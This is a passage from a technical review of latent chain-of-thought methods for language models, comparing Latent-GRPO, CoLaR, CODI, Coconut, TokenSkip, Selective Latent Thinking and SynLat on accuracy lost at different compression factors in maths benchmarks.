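latent token = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₁₀e₁₀

Here e₁ to e₁₀ are the embeddings of the ten words, and p₁ to p₁₀ are their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. CoLaR also combines embeddings, but its targets weight consecutive words of one chain equally, whereas a Latent-SFT token can weight some words more than others. Every Latent-SFT token stays within the range of real embeddings.

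The probabilities let the program sample easily by adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each one, then converting the results into weights with a softmax. It uses Gumbel noise because picking the word with the highest noisy score is equivalent to drawing a word directly from the probabilities.

Suppose the model gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "5" a weight of 0.4 at the start of the spoons problem. If the noise is −0.3 for "21" and +0.8 for "5", the new weights are about one third for "21" and two thirds for "5". Another draw of the noise would give a different mixture, and so a different attempt.

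### How Latent-GRPO updates a mixture

An earlier method called Soft-GRPO already applied GRPO to such mixtures, but Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-GRPO*, found that it barely helped on easy problems and lowered accuracy on hard ones. They blame the direction of its updates. For each word in the mixture, the push on the logarithm of its probability is roughly

push = advantage × (1 − exp(−noise))

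In the spoons example, if the attempt reaches the right answer and has an advantage of +1, the push is +0.55 for "5" but −0.35 for "21". Training therefore lowers the probability of "21", even though it was part of a successful latent token.

Latent-GRPO adds the same constant to all the noise values so that every one is positive. The softmax ignores a shared constant, so the latent token is unchanged, but a right answer now pushes up every word in the mixture. With a constant of 1.5, the pushes become +0.70 for "21" and +0.90 for "5". Lowering "21" wasn't obviously a mistake, since the mixture that succeeded contained less of it than the model had proposed, but when Deng and colleagues removed the constant, accuracy collapsed on both easy and hard problems.

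They also give attempts that reach the length limit without finishing an advantage of zero and exclude them from the group's mean, because a few overlong chains would otherwise distort the scores of the rest. When several attempts are correct, they use only the most probable one to update the first latent token. Reinforcing several correct openings at once could produce an unusable average of them, a problem that CCoT and CoLaR also have when a question has several possible solutions. This is less of a risk for later latent tokens, since the attempts have already diverged.

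### Compression or better training

Unlike Tan and colleagues, Deng and colleagues also trained written chains with GRPO. The easy sets in the table are GSM8K, GSM-Hard, SVAMP and MultiArith, and the hard sets are MATH-500, GPQA, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Each cell gives average accuracy and length.

| Training | Easy sets, Llama 3.2 1B | Hard sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written chains, supervised | 52.7%, 63.2 tokens | 29.9%, 4,798 tokens |
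| Written chains, then GRPO | 58.0%, 94.2 tokens | 37.5%, 5,466 tokens |
| Latent-SFT | 50.5%, 19.8 tokens | 27.0%, 1,309 tokens |
| Latent-SFT, then Soft-GRPO | 50.7%, 19.7 tokens | 24.4%, 1,491 tokens |
| Latent-SFT, then Latent-GRPO | 58.3%, 21.2 tokens | 41.7%, 1,649 tokens |

Compression alone leaves Latent-SFT 3 points behind written chains on the hard sets. Reinforcement learning then adds 14.8 points to the latent model and 7.5 to the model that writes out its chains, so the latent model finishes 4.3 points ahead with less than a third of the tokens.

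Part of the difference may come from length limits. Deng and colleagues capped written chains at 8,192 tokens in GRPO training, and on the 2024 AIME those chains averaged 7,500. If the same cap applied in testing, many must have been cut off before reaching an answer. The latent model averaged 2,548 tokens on the same test, well below its own cap of 4,096. It also scored ten points higher, a difference of only three problems on a 30-problem test.

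The cap can't easily explain the latent model's lead on MATH-500, where it scored 80.4% against 75.2% for written chains, which averaged 2,982 tokens. On GPQA, written chains scored higher, 38.3% to 36.7%.

The written-chain baseline may also have been weaker than it should have been. On the easy sets, its accuracy collapsed during training, while Latent-GRPO remained stable for 10,000 steps. The rule that discards unfinished attempts would work equally well for written chains, but Deng and colleagues present it only as part of the latent method.

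The fourfold saving on the easy sets also calls for caution, because some of it may come from leaving out the prose. The supervised written chains average 77 tokens on GSM8K, about as long as chains in full sentences, whereas equation chains take about 25. Latent-SFT, which Deng and colleagues trained with a compression ratio of two, uses 22 tokens including the answer. That is about right for half of an equation chain but far too few for half of a sentence chain.

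*Selective Latent Thinking* compares against Latent-GRPO, but every accuracy it lists for Latent-GRPO matches the original paper's to two decimal places. These scores can't come from a new training run, so they don't confirm that the training results can be replicated.

The same paper provides separate evidence from a variant with a learned gate that chooses between written and latent tokens. Reinforcement learning raised this variant's GSM8K accuracy from 50.2% to 77.1%, so a second group has seen a large gain with mixtures of embeddings. In a control run where the reward depended only on correctness and the gate was free to change from the start, the share of latent tokens in the reasoning fell from 73.8% to 16.9%, and accuracy reached 77.3%.

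A model that wrote out most of its reasoning did as well as one that kept most of it latent. In that experiment, the accuracy came from reinforcement learning, and the latent tokens roughly halved the length, from 29.7 tokens to 15.5.

Shortening written chains directly can reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* tested GRPO on written chains with a penalty of 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, the average chain on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, but accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. The form of the penalty may explain the drop. When every attempt in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in length, and dividing by their standard deviation makes those small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong does in other groups. The model then learns to write shorter chains that are still wrong. CoLaR's reward gives such groups no weight, so a gentler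 penalty on written chains might work better.

### Several attempts at test time

Sampling can also help after training, because a model can attempt a question many times and a program can choose among the answers. Deng and colleagues tested repeated sampling by adding Gumbel noise at test time. With 64 attempts per problem, Latent-GRPO found the right answer at least once for up to 50.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 23.3% for written chains trained with GRPO. With a single attempt, adding noise made the results worse.

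*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models with no built-in randomness, including Coconut and CODI. It introduced randomness either by switching off random parts of the network during each attempt (dropout) or by adding Gaussian noise to the latent tokens. Dropout usually led to more correct answers.

Latent-SFT solved 44.5% of GSM8K problems in a single noise-free attempt, and 64.9% when only one of 16 attempts had to be right. Render-of-Thought gained much less, rising from 37.5% to 39.7% on its four-billion-parameter model.

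These figures hold only if someone can recognise the right answer among the attempts. You et al. therefore trained a scoring model to choose among them. For every latent token in a sampled chain, they completed the solution 128 times and recorded how often the answer was right. The scorer learned from these records to rank competing latent tokens at the same step, and the final answer comes from the chain with the highest total score.

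The scorer achieves little of the gain possible from multiple attempts. With four attempts, Coconut on GPT-2 found a right answer for 46.7% of GSM8K problems, but the answer the scorer chose was right for only 34.5%, compared with 34.0% for a single attempt. You et al.'s claim that Coconut with several attempts is more accurate than a written chain of thought, which scored 42.9%, holds only if a problem counts as solved when any attempt is right. A user without the answer key can't get that accuracy.

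In a separate comparison, the scorer reached 35.4% on GSM8K and a simple majority vote reached 33.6%. The paper gives the number of attempts as eight in one place and 32 in another. Sampling and scoring 32 latent chains took 1.71 seconds per question on an Nvidia H100 chip, while one written chain took 0.40 seconds and was right more often.

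## How much accuracy is lost as compression rises

Published accuracies can't be compared directly by compression factor, because the same latent method on the same model can score 13% in one paper and 56% in another. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) provide a useful check by retraining Coconut and CODI on Llama 3.2 1B with the released code and training both baselines as well.

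The compression factors in the table below count only latent tokens, not the markers around them. The recovered share appears only where a single paper reports both baselines, and a negative share means the latent method scored below direct answering.

| Method and source of the scores | Model | Test set and chains | Compression factor | Direct | Latent | Written | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
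| CoLaR, Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 2.0 | none | 40.1% | 49.4% | unknown |
| CoLaR, *Selective Latent Thinking* | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, sentences | 2.1 | 21.2% | 17.2% | 53.5% | −12% |
| CoLaR, *Selective Latent Thinking* | Qwen3 4B | GSM8K, sentences | 2.0 | 38.4% | 50.7% | 82.2% | 28% |
| Render-of-Thought, Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 4B | GSM8K, sentences | 4.0 | 26.2% | 37.8% | 81.2% | 21% |
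| Coconut, Hao and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K, equations | 4.2 | 16.5% | 34.1% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Coconut, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 4.2 | 30.1% | 35.7% | 59.4% | 19% |
| CODI, Shen and colleagues | GPT-2 | GSM8K, equations | 4.2 | 19.1% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 98% |
| CODI, Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 4.2 | 30.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% | 80% |
| CODI, Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 4.2 | 30.1% | 56.0% | 59.4% | 88% |
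| CoLaR, Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, equations | 4.6 | none | 26.8% | 49.4% | unknown |
| CoLaR with reinforcement learning, Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 9.5 | none | 52.4% | 54.6% | unknown |
| CCoT, Cheng and Van Durme | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K, sentences | 10 | 8.9% | 17.9% | 31.5% | 40% |
| CODI, Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K, sentences | 11.5 | 30.9% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 81% |
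| CoLaR with reinforcement learning, Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | MATH | 13 | none | 7.1% | 9.7% | unknown |
| CCoT, Cheng and Van Durme | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K, sentences | 20 | 8.9% | 15.1% | 31.5% | 27% |
| CoLaR with reinforcement learning, Tan and colleagues | Qwen 1.5B | MATH | 21 | none | 14.3% | 23.5% | unknown |

The two rows from Dilgren and Wiegreffe give the best-controlled comparison because Coconut and CODI had the same model, training problems, baselines and number of latent tokens. CODI recovered 88% of the gap, while Coconut recovered 19%. The CODI result from Shen and colleagues on the same model is close enough to include in this comparison.

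CoLaR's two results on equation chains come from the same trained model, so they can be compared with each other. Raising the compression factor from two to five lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13.3 points. These results can't be ranked against CODI's by recovered share, because Tan and colleagues didn't train a direct-answer model.

We can learn very little from comparing rows with similar compression factors but different chains. CODI recovers about 80% at factors of both 4.2 and 11.5, but it uses six latent tokens in each case, and only the wordiness of the original chain changes. CCoT recovers 40% at a factor of 10 and CODI recovers 81% at 11.5, but they use different base models, and CODI had about 40 times as many training problems. The MATH rows compare latent models trained with reinforcement learning to written-chain models trained without it.

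### Five sets of scores for one model

Most of the disagreement is about Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K. The table gives five groups' scores for this model on that benchmark, including the Coconut score of 45.3% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe quote from Shen and colleagues.

| Source | Direct | Coconut | CODI | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | none | 23.1% | 13.3% | 49.4% |
| *Selective Latent Thinking*, sentence chains | 21.2% | 24.2% | none | 53.5% |
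| Wei and colleagues | 28.8% | 33.2% | 52.7% | 58.4% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | 30.1% | 35.7% | 56.0% | 59.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 30.9% | 45.3% | 55.6% | 61.6% |

Accuracy rises from the top of the table to the bottom for direct answers, Coconut and written chains. This suggests that the groups differed in how well they trained their models overall, and that particular latent methods also had problems.

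CODI's 13.3% clearly comes from a failed reproduction. It is below every direct-answer score in the table and below the 19.8% that Tan and colleagues got from iCoT, which uses no reasoning tokens. Tan and colleagues wrote their own version of CODI because Shen and colleagues had not yet released code.

A lack of computing time doesn't obviously explain the failure. Tan and colleagues stopped every method after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) or 12 hours, whichever came first. They describe using eight A100 chips for supervised training, so the CODI run could have used up to 96 chip-hours if it had all eight. Shen and colleagues trained for 10 epochs in about 48 hours on one A100.

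The settings differed more. Tan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001, while Shen and colleagues used 0.0008 with half the batch size. Shen and colleagues also multiplied the distillation loss by 20 on Llama, because the loss was much smaller there than on GPT-2. Tan and colleagues don't report what loss weight they used. If they left it at 1, the latent tokens would have received very little supervision, though that alone shouldn't make a model less accurate than answering directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the released code with Shen and colleagues' learning rate and loss weight, so their 56.0% confirms that the recipe works but doesn't show how much the result depends on those two settings.

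The 12-hour training limit may matter more for Coconut, which trains more slowly than CoLaR and so completes fewer epochs. Tan and colleagues don't report how many epochs each method completed.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Llama with Coconut for 10 epochs. The first three used full written chains, and each of the next six replaced one more step with one latent token. They got 35.7% accuracy and suspect that the published 45.3% came from different settings. They defend their result by pointing out that Hao and colleagues got 31.7% with the larger Llama 3.2 3B. That is weak support, since a larger model scoring lower suggests that the training settings matter. Wei and colleagues' 33.2% is better support because they used the same model as Dilgren and Wiegreffe.

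The 24.2% figure in *Selective Latent Thinking* adds little evidence. The paper describes its Llama results as its own, but its Coconut scores on GSM-Hard and SVAMP exactly match those of Tan and colleagues, even though its reasoning chains are supposed to be sentences instead of equations.

### What remains of CoLaR's 14.1-point lead

CoLaR's claimed lead over Coconut is an average across four test sets, with CoLaR at a compression factor of five. About four fifths of the lead comes from MultiArith, where Tan and colleagues report 86.4% accuracy for CoLaR and 41.1% for Coconut. The lead is 7.7 points on SVAMP, 3.7 on GSM8K and 0.4 on GSM-Hard.

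On GSM8K, the better-trained versions of Coconut reverse the result, scoring 33.2% and 35.7%, well above CoLaR's 26.8%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't test on MultiArith, but Coconut's score there looks too low as well. Shen and colleagues got 70.9% from the same base model answering directly, almost 30 points more than Tan and colleagues got from Coconut.

Shen and colleagues' four scores for CODI on Llama average 56.4% with six latent tokens. CoLaR averages 41.7% with 4.6 latent tokens and 48.8% with ten. Taken at face value, CODI is ahead by 14.7 points at a similar length.

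Some of CODI's lead over CoLaR comes from a stronger starting point, since written chains average 60.8% accuracy in Shen and colleagues' tests of CODI and 53.6% in Tan and colleagues' tests of CoLaR. Compared with its own written chains, CODI loses 4.4 points with six latent tokens, while CoLaR loses 4.8 points with ten and 11.9 points with 4.6. CoLaR has therefore not been shown to be more accurate than a properly trained latent method. However, its length is adjustable, unlike CODI's, and its scores might rise with better training, since it started from the weakest of the five written-chain models.

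### The missing direct-answer baseline

CoLaR has no reported direct-answer score, and borrowing one from other papers gives contradictory results. At a compression factor of five, CoLaR scores 26.8% on GSM8K, which is 5.6 points above the direct-answer score in *Selective Latent Thinking* but 4.1 points below the one from Shen and colleagues. Using Tan and colleagues' written-chain score, the share of the written chain's gain over direct answering that CoLaR recovers would be 20% with the first direct-answer score and −22% with the second.

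CoLaR beats both direct-answer baselines on easier problems. At a compression factor of five, it scored 48.4% on SVAMP, compared with 43.7% and 44.1% for the baselines, and 86.4% on MultiArith, compared with 41.7% and 70.9%. At a factor of two, it scored 40.1% on GSM8K, also higher than every direct-answer score in the table.

The direct-answer score also depends on what else the model is trained to do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single Llama model to answer in three ways: directly, with CODI's latent tokens, and with a written chain. It scored 36.1% when answering directly, 33.7% with latent tokens, and 53.6% with a written chain. The model trained only on answers scored 30.1%.

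CODI's latent tokens recovered no accuracy in that model. Cywiński and colleagues had run the same kind of experiment in 2025, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe quote their scores as 36.7% for direct answers, 41.6% with latent tokens and 42.1% with written chains. Latent tokens added about five points, far less than the 24.7-point gap between Shen and colleagues' two Llama models. Both experiments suggest that training on written chains also improves direct answers, and that the usual baseline, which is not trained on chains, makes latent tokens look more useful than they are.

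### CoLaR on full sentences

CoLaR's published results on small models mostly use reasoning chains written as equations. *Selective Latent Thinking* compares CoLaR with both baselines on chains written in sentences, at a compression factor of about two.

| Test set | Llama 3.2 1B: direct | CoLaR | Written | Qwen3 4B: direct | CoLaR | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 17.2% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 50.7% | 82.2% |
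| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 3.9% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 12.7% | 50.2% |
| SVAMP | 43.7% | 34.4% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 54.7% | 84.2% |
| MultiArith | 41.7% | 70.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 84.9% | 100% |
| Average | 27.7% | 31.4% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 50.7% | 79.2% |

On Llama, CoLaR recovers 13% of the average gap. That gain comes entirely from MultiArith, and CoLaR does worse than direct answering on the other three datasets. On Qwen, it averages four points below direct answering and beats it only on GSM8K.

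These results are far worse than Tan and colleagues' own on chains of similar length. In their tests with longer chains, a one-billion-parameter Llama scored 47.5% on GSM8K with 93 written tokens and 40.4% with 49 latent ones, a loss of 7 points. *Selective Latent Thinking* reports a loss of 36. The training data probably differed, since Tan and colleagues adjusted this experiment to match another method's settings, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

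The CoLaR runs may therefore have been poorly tuned. *Selective Latent Thinking* lists detailed settings for its own method but none for these runs, and doesn't specify which of CoLaR's two losses it used. On equation chains, the paper's own CoLaR run matched the published 40.1% with the squared-error loss but reached only 23.3% with the Gaussian likelihood. The origin of the Qwen figures is also unclear, because the paper's list of results it measured itself omits CoLaR and the written chains on that model.

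Sentence chains may still be harder for CoLaR than equations, because they need about three times as many latent tokens at the same compression factor, which gives errors more steps in which to accumulate. But the sharp fall in this re-evaluation probably overstates the difficulty, and the 7-point loss reported by Tan and colleagues is a better estimate of how much accuracy a well-tuned version would lose.

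*Selective Latent Thinking* also tested whether CoLaR's training damages other abilities. The official CoLaR model scored 25.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, compared with 46.1% for the original Llama model. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the score fell from 61.6% to 50.8%. The paper attributes these declines to uniform compression, but it includes no comparison with a model trained on the same problems with written chains, so long training on only school mathematics might have caused much of the decline.

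### Dropping words instead

A latent method also has to compete with shorter written chains. *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on shortened versions of its own correct solutions. It uses LLMLingua-2 to rate each token's importance and drops the lowest-rated tokens until the chain reaches the desired length. Each training example includes the fraction of tokens kept, so a user can choose that fraction at test time.

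One chain in the paper shrinks to fragments such as "Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21", which a person can follow and a language model could expand back into sentences. Training a seven-billion-parameter model takes about two hours on two consumer graphics cards.

The table shows TokenSkip's results when it keeps about half the chain. The Llama results come from Xia and colleagues. The Qwen results come from Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), who ran TokenSkip as a baseline in *CtrlCoT*.

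| Model and test set | Full chain | TokenSkip | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 86.2%, 213 tokens | 78.2%, 113 tokens | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 83.2%, 317 tokens | 71.7%, 157 tokens | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.6%, 299 tokens | 83.4%, 149 tokens | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, GSM8K | 93.0%, 314 tokens | 90.4%, 158 tokens | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 48.6%, 503 tokens | 40.2%, 292 tokens | 8.4 |
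| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH-500 | 63.2%, 576 tokens | 39.8%, 337 tokens | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 71.2%, 575 tokens | 50.4%, 326 tokens | 20.8 |

Lighter pruning reduces accuracy much less. On MATH-500, Xia and colleagues' Llama model lost 1.9 points when it kept 70% of the chain. Some of the loss at half length may come from cut-off answers, because Xia and colleagues reduced the maximum output length in proportion to the fraction kept.

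Better pruning also reduces the loss. LLMLingua-2 was built for general text and can discard numbers or operators, so Fan and colleagues first have a model rewrite its solutions more concisely, then train the pruner to keep the mathematics. On MATH-500, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% with 226 tokens, beating TokenSkip by 7.6 points while using 100 fewer tokens. That was still 13 points below its score with the full chain.

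*Selective Latent Thinking* compares TokenSkip and CoLaR on Qwen3 4B. TokenSkip averaged 73.5% accuracy with 40 tokens, and CoLaR averaged 50.7% with 37. By the paper's baselines, TokenSkip recovered 77% of the accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out the reasoning, while CoLaR recovered none. The doubts about CoLaR's tuning apply here too, and the paper doesn't make clear where its TokenSkip figures for this model come from. Even so, CoLaR would have to gain about 23 points to match TokenSkip, whose shortened reasoning people can still read.

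Equation chains are even harder to beat on school problems. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, a model using written equations scored 49.4% with 26 tokens. Their similar-sized model using compressed versions of longer chains scored 40.4% with 49 latent tokens.

Latent tokens are more accurate than readable reasoning when the readable reasoning is very short. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only the operators and results of each step, and it scored 35.7% on GSM8K, eight points below CODI. Readable chains of that length evidently lack something that CODI's latent tokens or training provide.

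On MATH-500, Tan and colleagues compare CoLaR after reinforcement learning, which scored 52.4% with 18 latent tokens, with TokenSkip, which scored 40.2% with 292 tokens. The TokenSkip figure is a weak baseline because it is Xia and colleagues' most heavily pruned result, from a model that scored only 48.6% with its full chains. Tan and colleagues' own written chains are a fairer readable baseline, since they scored 54.6% with 168 tokens and so were more accurate than either method and shorter than the pruned chains.

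### Losses at a factor of about two

Halving an equation chain reduces accuracy only slightly on easy school problems. CoLaR loses about 2 points on MultiArith and 5 on SVAMP, though the re-evaluation on chains written as sentences shows that this result depends on how the model is trained. On GSM8K, the loss is about 6 to 9 points in Tan and colleagues' own experiments.

Accuracy falls much more on hard problems. Tan and colleagues trained a version of CoLaR without random latent tokens and evaluated it on the full MATH test. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it used 99 latent tokens in place of 209 written ones, and accuracy fell from 23.5% to 9.0%. With Llama 3.2 1B, it used 134 latent tokens, and accuracy fell from 9.7% to 3.1%. In the tests on MATH-500, the small Llama model's accuracy fell from 28.6% to 19.8%. TokenSkip also lost a lot of accuracy on that set, so part of the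 loss comes from shortening these solutions at all, whether into text or vectors.

### Losses at factors of three to five

Here the training method affects accuracy more than the compression factor does. When six latent tokens replace an equation chain, CODI loses 3 to 6 points of accuracy on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B, while CoLaR loses 23 at nearly the same compression factor. CODI also loses 3 points on MultiArith and 6 on SVAMP. Wei and colleagues' results with CODI suggest that the loss grows with model size, reaching 10.6 points at eight billion parameters.

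Mixing text with latent tokens also lowers accuracy more on hard problem sets than on easy ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, *Selective Latent Thinking* cut the average chain from 280 tokens to 80. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiArith but fell from 91.3% to 76.4% on GSM8K and from 54.7% to 39.3% on GSM-Hard. In a separate test on equation chains, letting one vector replace up to seven tokens instead of four lowered GSM8K accuracy from 45.0% to 33.5% and saved only about two more tokens per problem.

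There is less evidence on harder mathematics. CoLaR with random latent tokens scored 8.9% on MATH with the Qwen model when it compressed chains by a factor of 3.7, compared with 9.0% at a factor of two, so most of the accuracy loss had already occurred at the lower compression. Latent-GRPO is the exception. It beat written chains on average on its hard sets with less than a third of the tokens, but only after reinforcement learning and against a baseline that may have been too weak.

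### Losses at factors of ten or more

On school problems, compression factors this high usually reflect wordy original chains. CODI recovers about four fifths of the gap on Llama at a factor of 11.5, while CCoT recovers between a quarter and two fifths at factors of 10 and 20.

On MATH, CoLaR after reinforcement learning gave 27% fewer correct answers than the written chain at a compression factor of 13, and 39% fewer at a factor of 21. Li and colleagues' method, which uses six or eight latent tokens, gave almost 50% fewer on Llama 3.2 3B. The eight-billion-parameter CoLaR model did much better on MATH-500 at a factor of 9.5, so a stronger base model may allow more compression, at least with reinforcement learning.

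## Why numbers and dependent steps are hard to compress

CCoT, CoLaR and CODI treat every part of a chain alike, whether it is a stock phrase or the result of a long multiplication. This may be why accuracy falls much more on some problem sets than on others. Some recent methods compress only the parts that seem safe to compress. According to separate theoretical work, skipping a step makes the answer much harder to learn, because the model has to infer how several inputs combine without seeing the intermediate results.

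### Drafting a few words before compressing them

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, a model writes part of its reasoning and compresses the rest. At each point in the chain, a small decoder reads the main model's hidden state and drafts the next few tokens. A gate gives each drafted token a confidence score, and the program accepts tokens from the start of the draft until a score falls below a threshold. A compressor turns the accepted tokens, at most five of them, into one latent token, which the main model takes as its next input. If the first drafted token scores below the threshold, the main model writes the next token as usual.

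In the spoons problem, the decoder could easily draft "21/7=" because the question supplies both numbers, and one latent token could replace it. The result, 3, requires a division, so the gate would be more likely to reject it and leave it to the main model. In the paper's examples, the model likewise compresses "20 *" but writes out computed results such as 1,300 and 24,650. Compression depends on how predictable a token is, so a number copied from the question can be as easy to compress as a word.

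In CCoT, true hidden states led to accurate answers, but predicted ones did not. Drafting avoids part of this difficulty because the compressor works on actual words. The main risk is that the draft is wrong. When the program accepted every draft on Qwen3 4B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.8% to 6.4%.

Training has three stages. First, the main model learns to continue a chain after a latent token by predicting the word that follows the compressed span. Next, the decoder learns to match the main model's word probabilities, and the gate learns to accept a token when each model's top choice is among the other's top three. Finally, GRPO trains all the parts together. A right answer earns 1 minus 0.01 for each token the main model writes, and a wrong answer earns 0. A right answer after 120 written tokens would earn −0.2, less than a wrong one, so the reward favours compressing long solutions even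 where that is unsafe.

### Leaving the numbers written

One experiment in the paper ran the trained compressor without the gate to test whether numbers need to stay as text. One setting compressed random spans of two to five tokens. Another kept every number as text and compressed only the words around it. The lengths in the table are for GSM-Hard, which repeats GSM8K's problems with much larger numbers.

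| Model and setting | Length compared with full chain | SVAMP | MultiArith | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, written chain | 100% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, random spans | about 30% | 60.5% | 98.3% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, numbers written | about 60% | 63.4% | 97.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, written chain | 100% | 85.5% | 100% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, random spans | about 30% | 78.0% | 95.6% | 17.3% |
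| Qwen3 4B, numbers written | about 80% | 84.6% | 100% | 51.8% |

On GSM-Hard, Qwen lost more than two thirds of its correct answers under random compression, and leaving the numbers written restored nearly all of them. But chains with the numbers left written are still about 80% as long as the originals, compared with about 30% for random compression, so the recovery could come from compressing less as well as from keeping the numbers. A fair control would compress random spans until 80% of the length remained, but the paper doesn't include one. The 54.7% is also uncertain, because the paper's main results give 50.2% for written chains with the same model on the same test.

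Llama lost only 2.5 points on GSM-Hard, but that is almost a fifth of the few problems it could solve. The tokenizers may explain part of the contrast with Qwen. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's keeps up to three digits together, so a random span is more likely to split a number in Qwen's case. Single digits would also be a problem for CoLaR's sums, which ignore order and would give 13 and 31 the same target.

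### Accuracy with the trained gate

With the gate and after reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 54.1% on four sets of school problems, compared with 56.9% with written chains. The average length fell from 62.1 tokens to 25.9.

These lengths seem to leave out the latent tokens, because two other tables in the paper label the same column as written tokens only. If the compressed chain still covers the content of 62 tokens, latent tokens replaced about 36 of them. At five tokens per latent token, that takes at least seven latent tokens, so the full reasoning length would be 33 or more and the compression factor would be below two.

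The chains in this test are full sentences, and much of what the model compresses is prose. In the same paper, Llama trained to write bare equations scored 57.0% with 21.4 tokens. Dropping the prose therefore shortened the chain more than selective compression did, without lowering accuracy. When the method compressed the equations, it averaged 54.4% with 11.5 tokens, again losing less than three points.

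The gate protected large numbers less well than the rule of writing out every number. On GSM-Hard, Qwen3 4B scored 35.1% with the gate and 50.2% with full chains, even though it still wrote 64 of the usual 117 tokens with the gate. The gate's decision about whether a token is safe to compress is based on the draft alone, whereas the rule only requires checking whether the token is a number.

The method also works outside arithmetic. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, Llama scored 34.8% with either form of reasoning, and the number of written tokens fell from 48.0 to 18.3.

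### Adding a gate to Latent-GRPO

The paper also adds a gate to Latent-SFT and Latent-GRPO, whose latent tokens are mixtures of word embeddings. At each position, the gate determines whether the model writes one token or generates a latent token that replaces two or three.

To train this gate, the program tries all three options at each position and measures how much harder the rest of the correct chain becomes to predict. It uses 20,000 problems that were not in the model's training set. On training problems, the model could reproduce the rest of the chain from memory, so compression seemed harmless at every position.

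This system provides a better-controlled test of whether the choice of tokens matters. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 52.7% on GSM8K when it wrote everything out. With the gate choosing what to compress, it scored 50.6% using half as many tokens. With random choices and about the same average compression, it scored 35.2%.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because it makes the length of each group unpredictable. The gated version, which chooses where to compress, scored 50.2% with 14.6 tokens. That is about 15 points above random choice but less than three above ordinary Latent-SFT, which compresses in regular groups and scored 47.6% with 14.9 tokens.

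After reinforcement learning, the gated model averaged 63.9% with 11.9 tokens on the four school sets, compared with 58.3% and 13.7 tokens for Latent-GRPO. Almost half the gain came from GSM8K. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores on harder problems rose less, from 41.7% to 43.4%.

Reinforcement learning also changed how many tokens the model compressed into each latent token. The share of positions that replaced three tokens fell from 39.7% to 9.0%, while the share that replaced two rose from 34.1% to 57.8%. Because the reward penalised a low share of latent tokens, the model compressed fewer tokens into each one instead of writing everything out.

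### Compressing whole phrases

*SynLat* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses grammar to decide where each compressed unit begins and ends. A parser divides every sentence into nested phrases, and SynLat takes phrases up to a maximum length as its units. A large teacher model, given the correct answer, marks the units that a smaller student model must keep as text. SynLat replaces the others with symbols from a fixed list, each representing a cluster of similar phrases.

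These symbols are new vocabulary entries rather than latent tokens. A symbol shared by many phrases is unlikely to preserve an exact number, so the reason to keep numbers as text is even stronger for this method.

Zhao and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the chain on Qwen3 8B, each of which shortened it by about 44%. The table's last column gives accuracy relative to the same model with uncompressed chains.

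| Unit of compression | Mean length, tokens | Formulas cut by a boundary | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical phrase | 3.6 | 5.9% | 94.0% |
| Five-token group | 4.7 | 41.6% | 91.4% |
| Five-token group with boundary protection | 4.6 | 15.7% | 92.2% |
| Whole step | 18.6 | 7.1% | 89.6% |

Splitting formulas seems to do some harm, but dividing the reasoning into whole steps performed worst, even though this rarely splits a formula. A step puts a number and the surrounding prose in one unit, so the model has to keep or replace both. With the length held nearly constant, the choice of boundaries changed accuracy by only a few points, so it can't by itself explain a collapse like the one on GSM-Hard.

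The student takes a compression level as part of its input, so one model covers several settings, as in CoLaR. At the highest level, its chains were about 65% shorter. The student averaged 69.3% accuracy over five test sets, compared with 77.9% for full chains and 57.2% for direct answers. Accuracy fell from 87.8% to 79.1% on MATH-500 and from 49.8% to 38.7% on the competition problems of OlympiadBench.

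### Steps that combine several values

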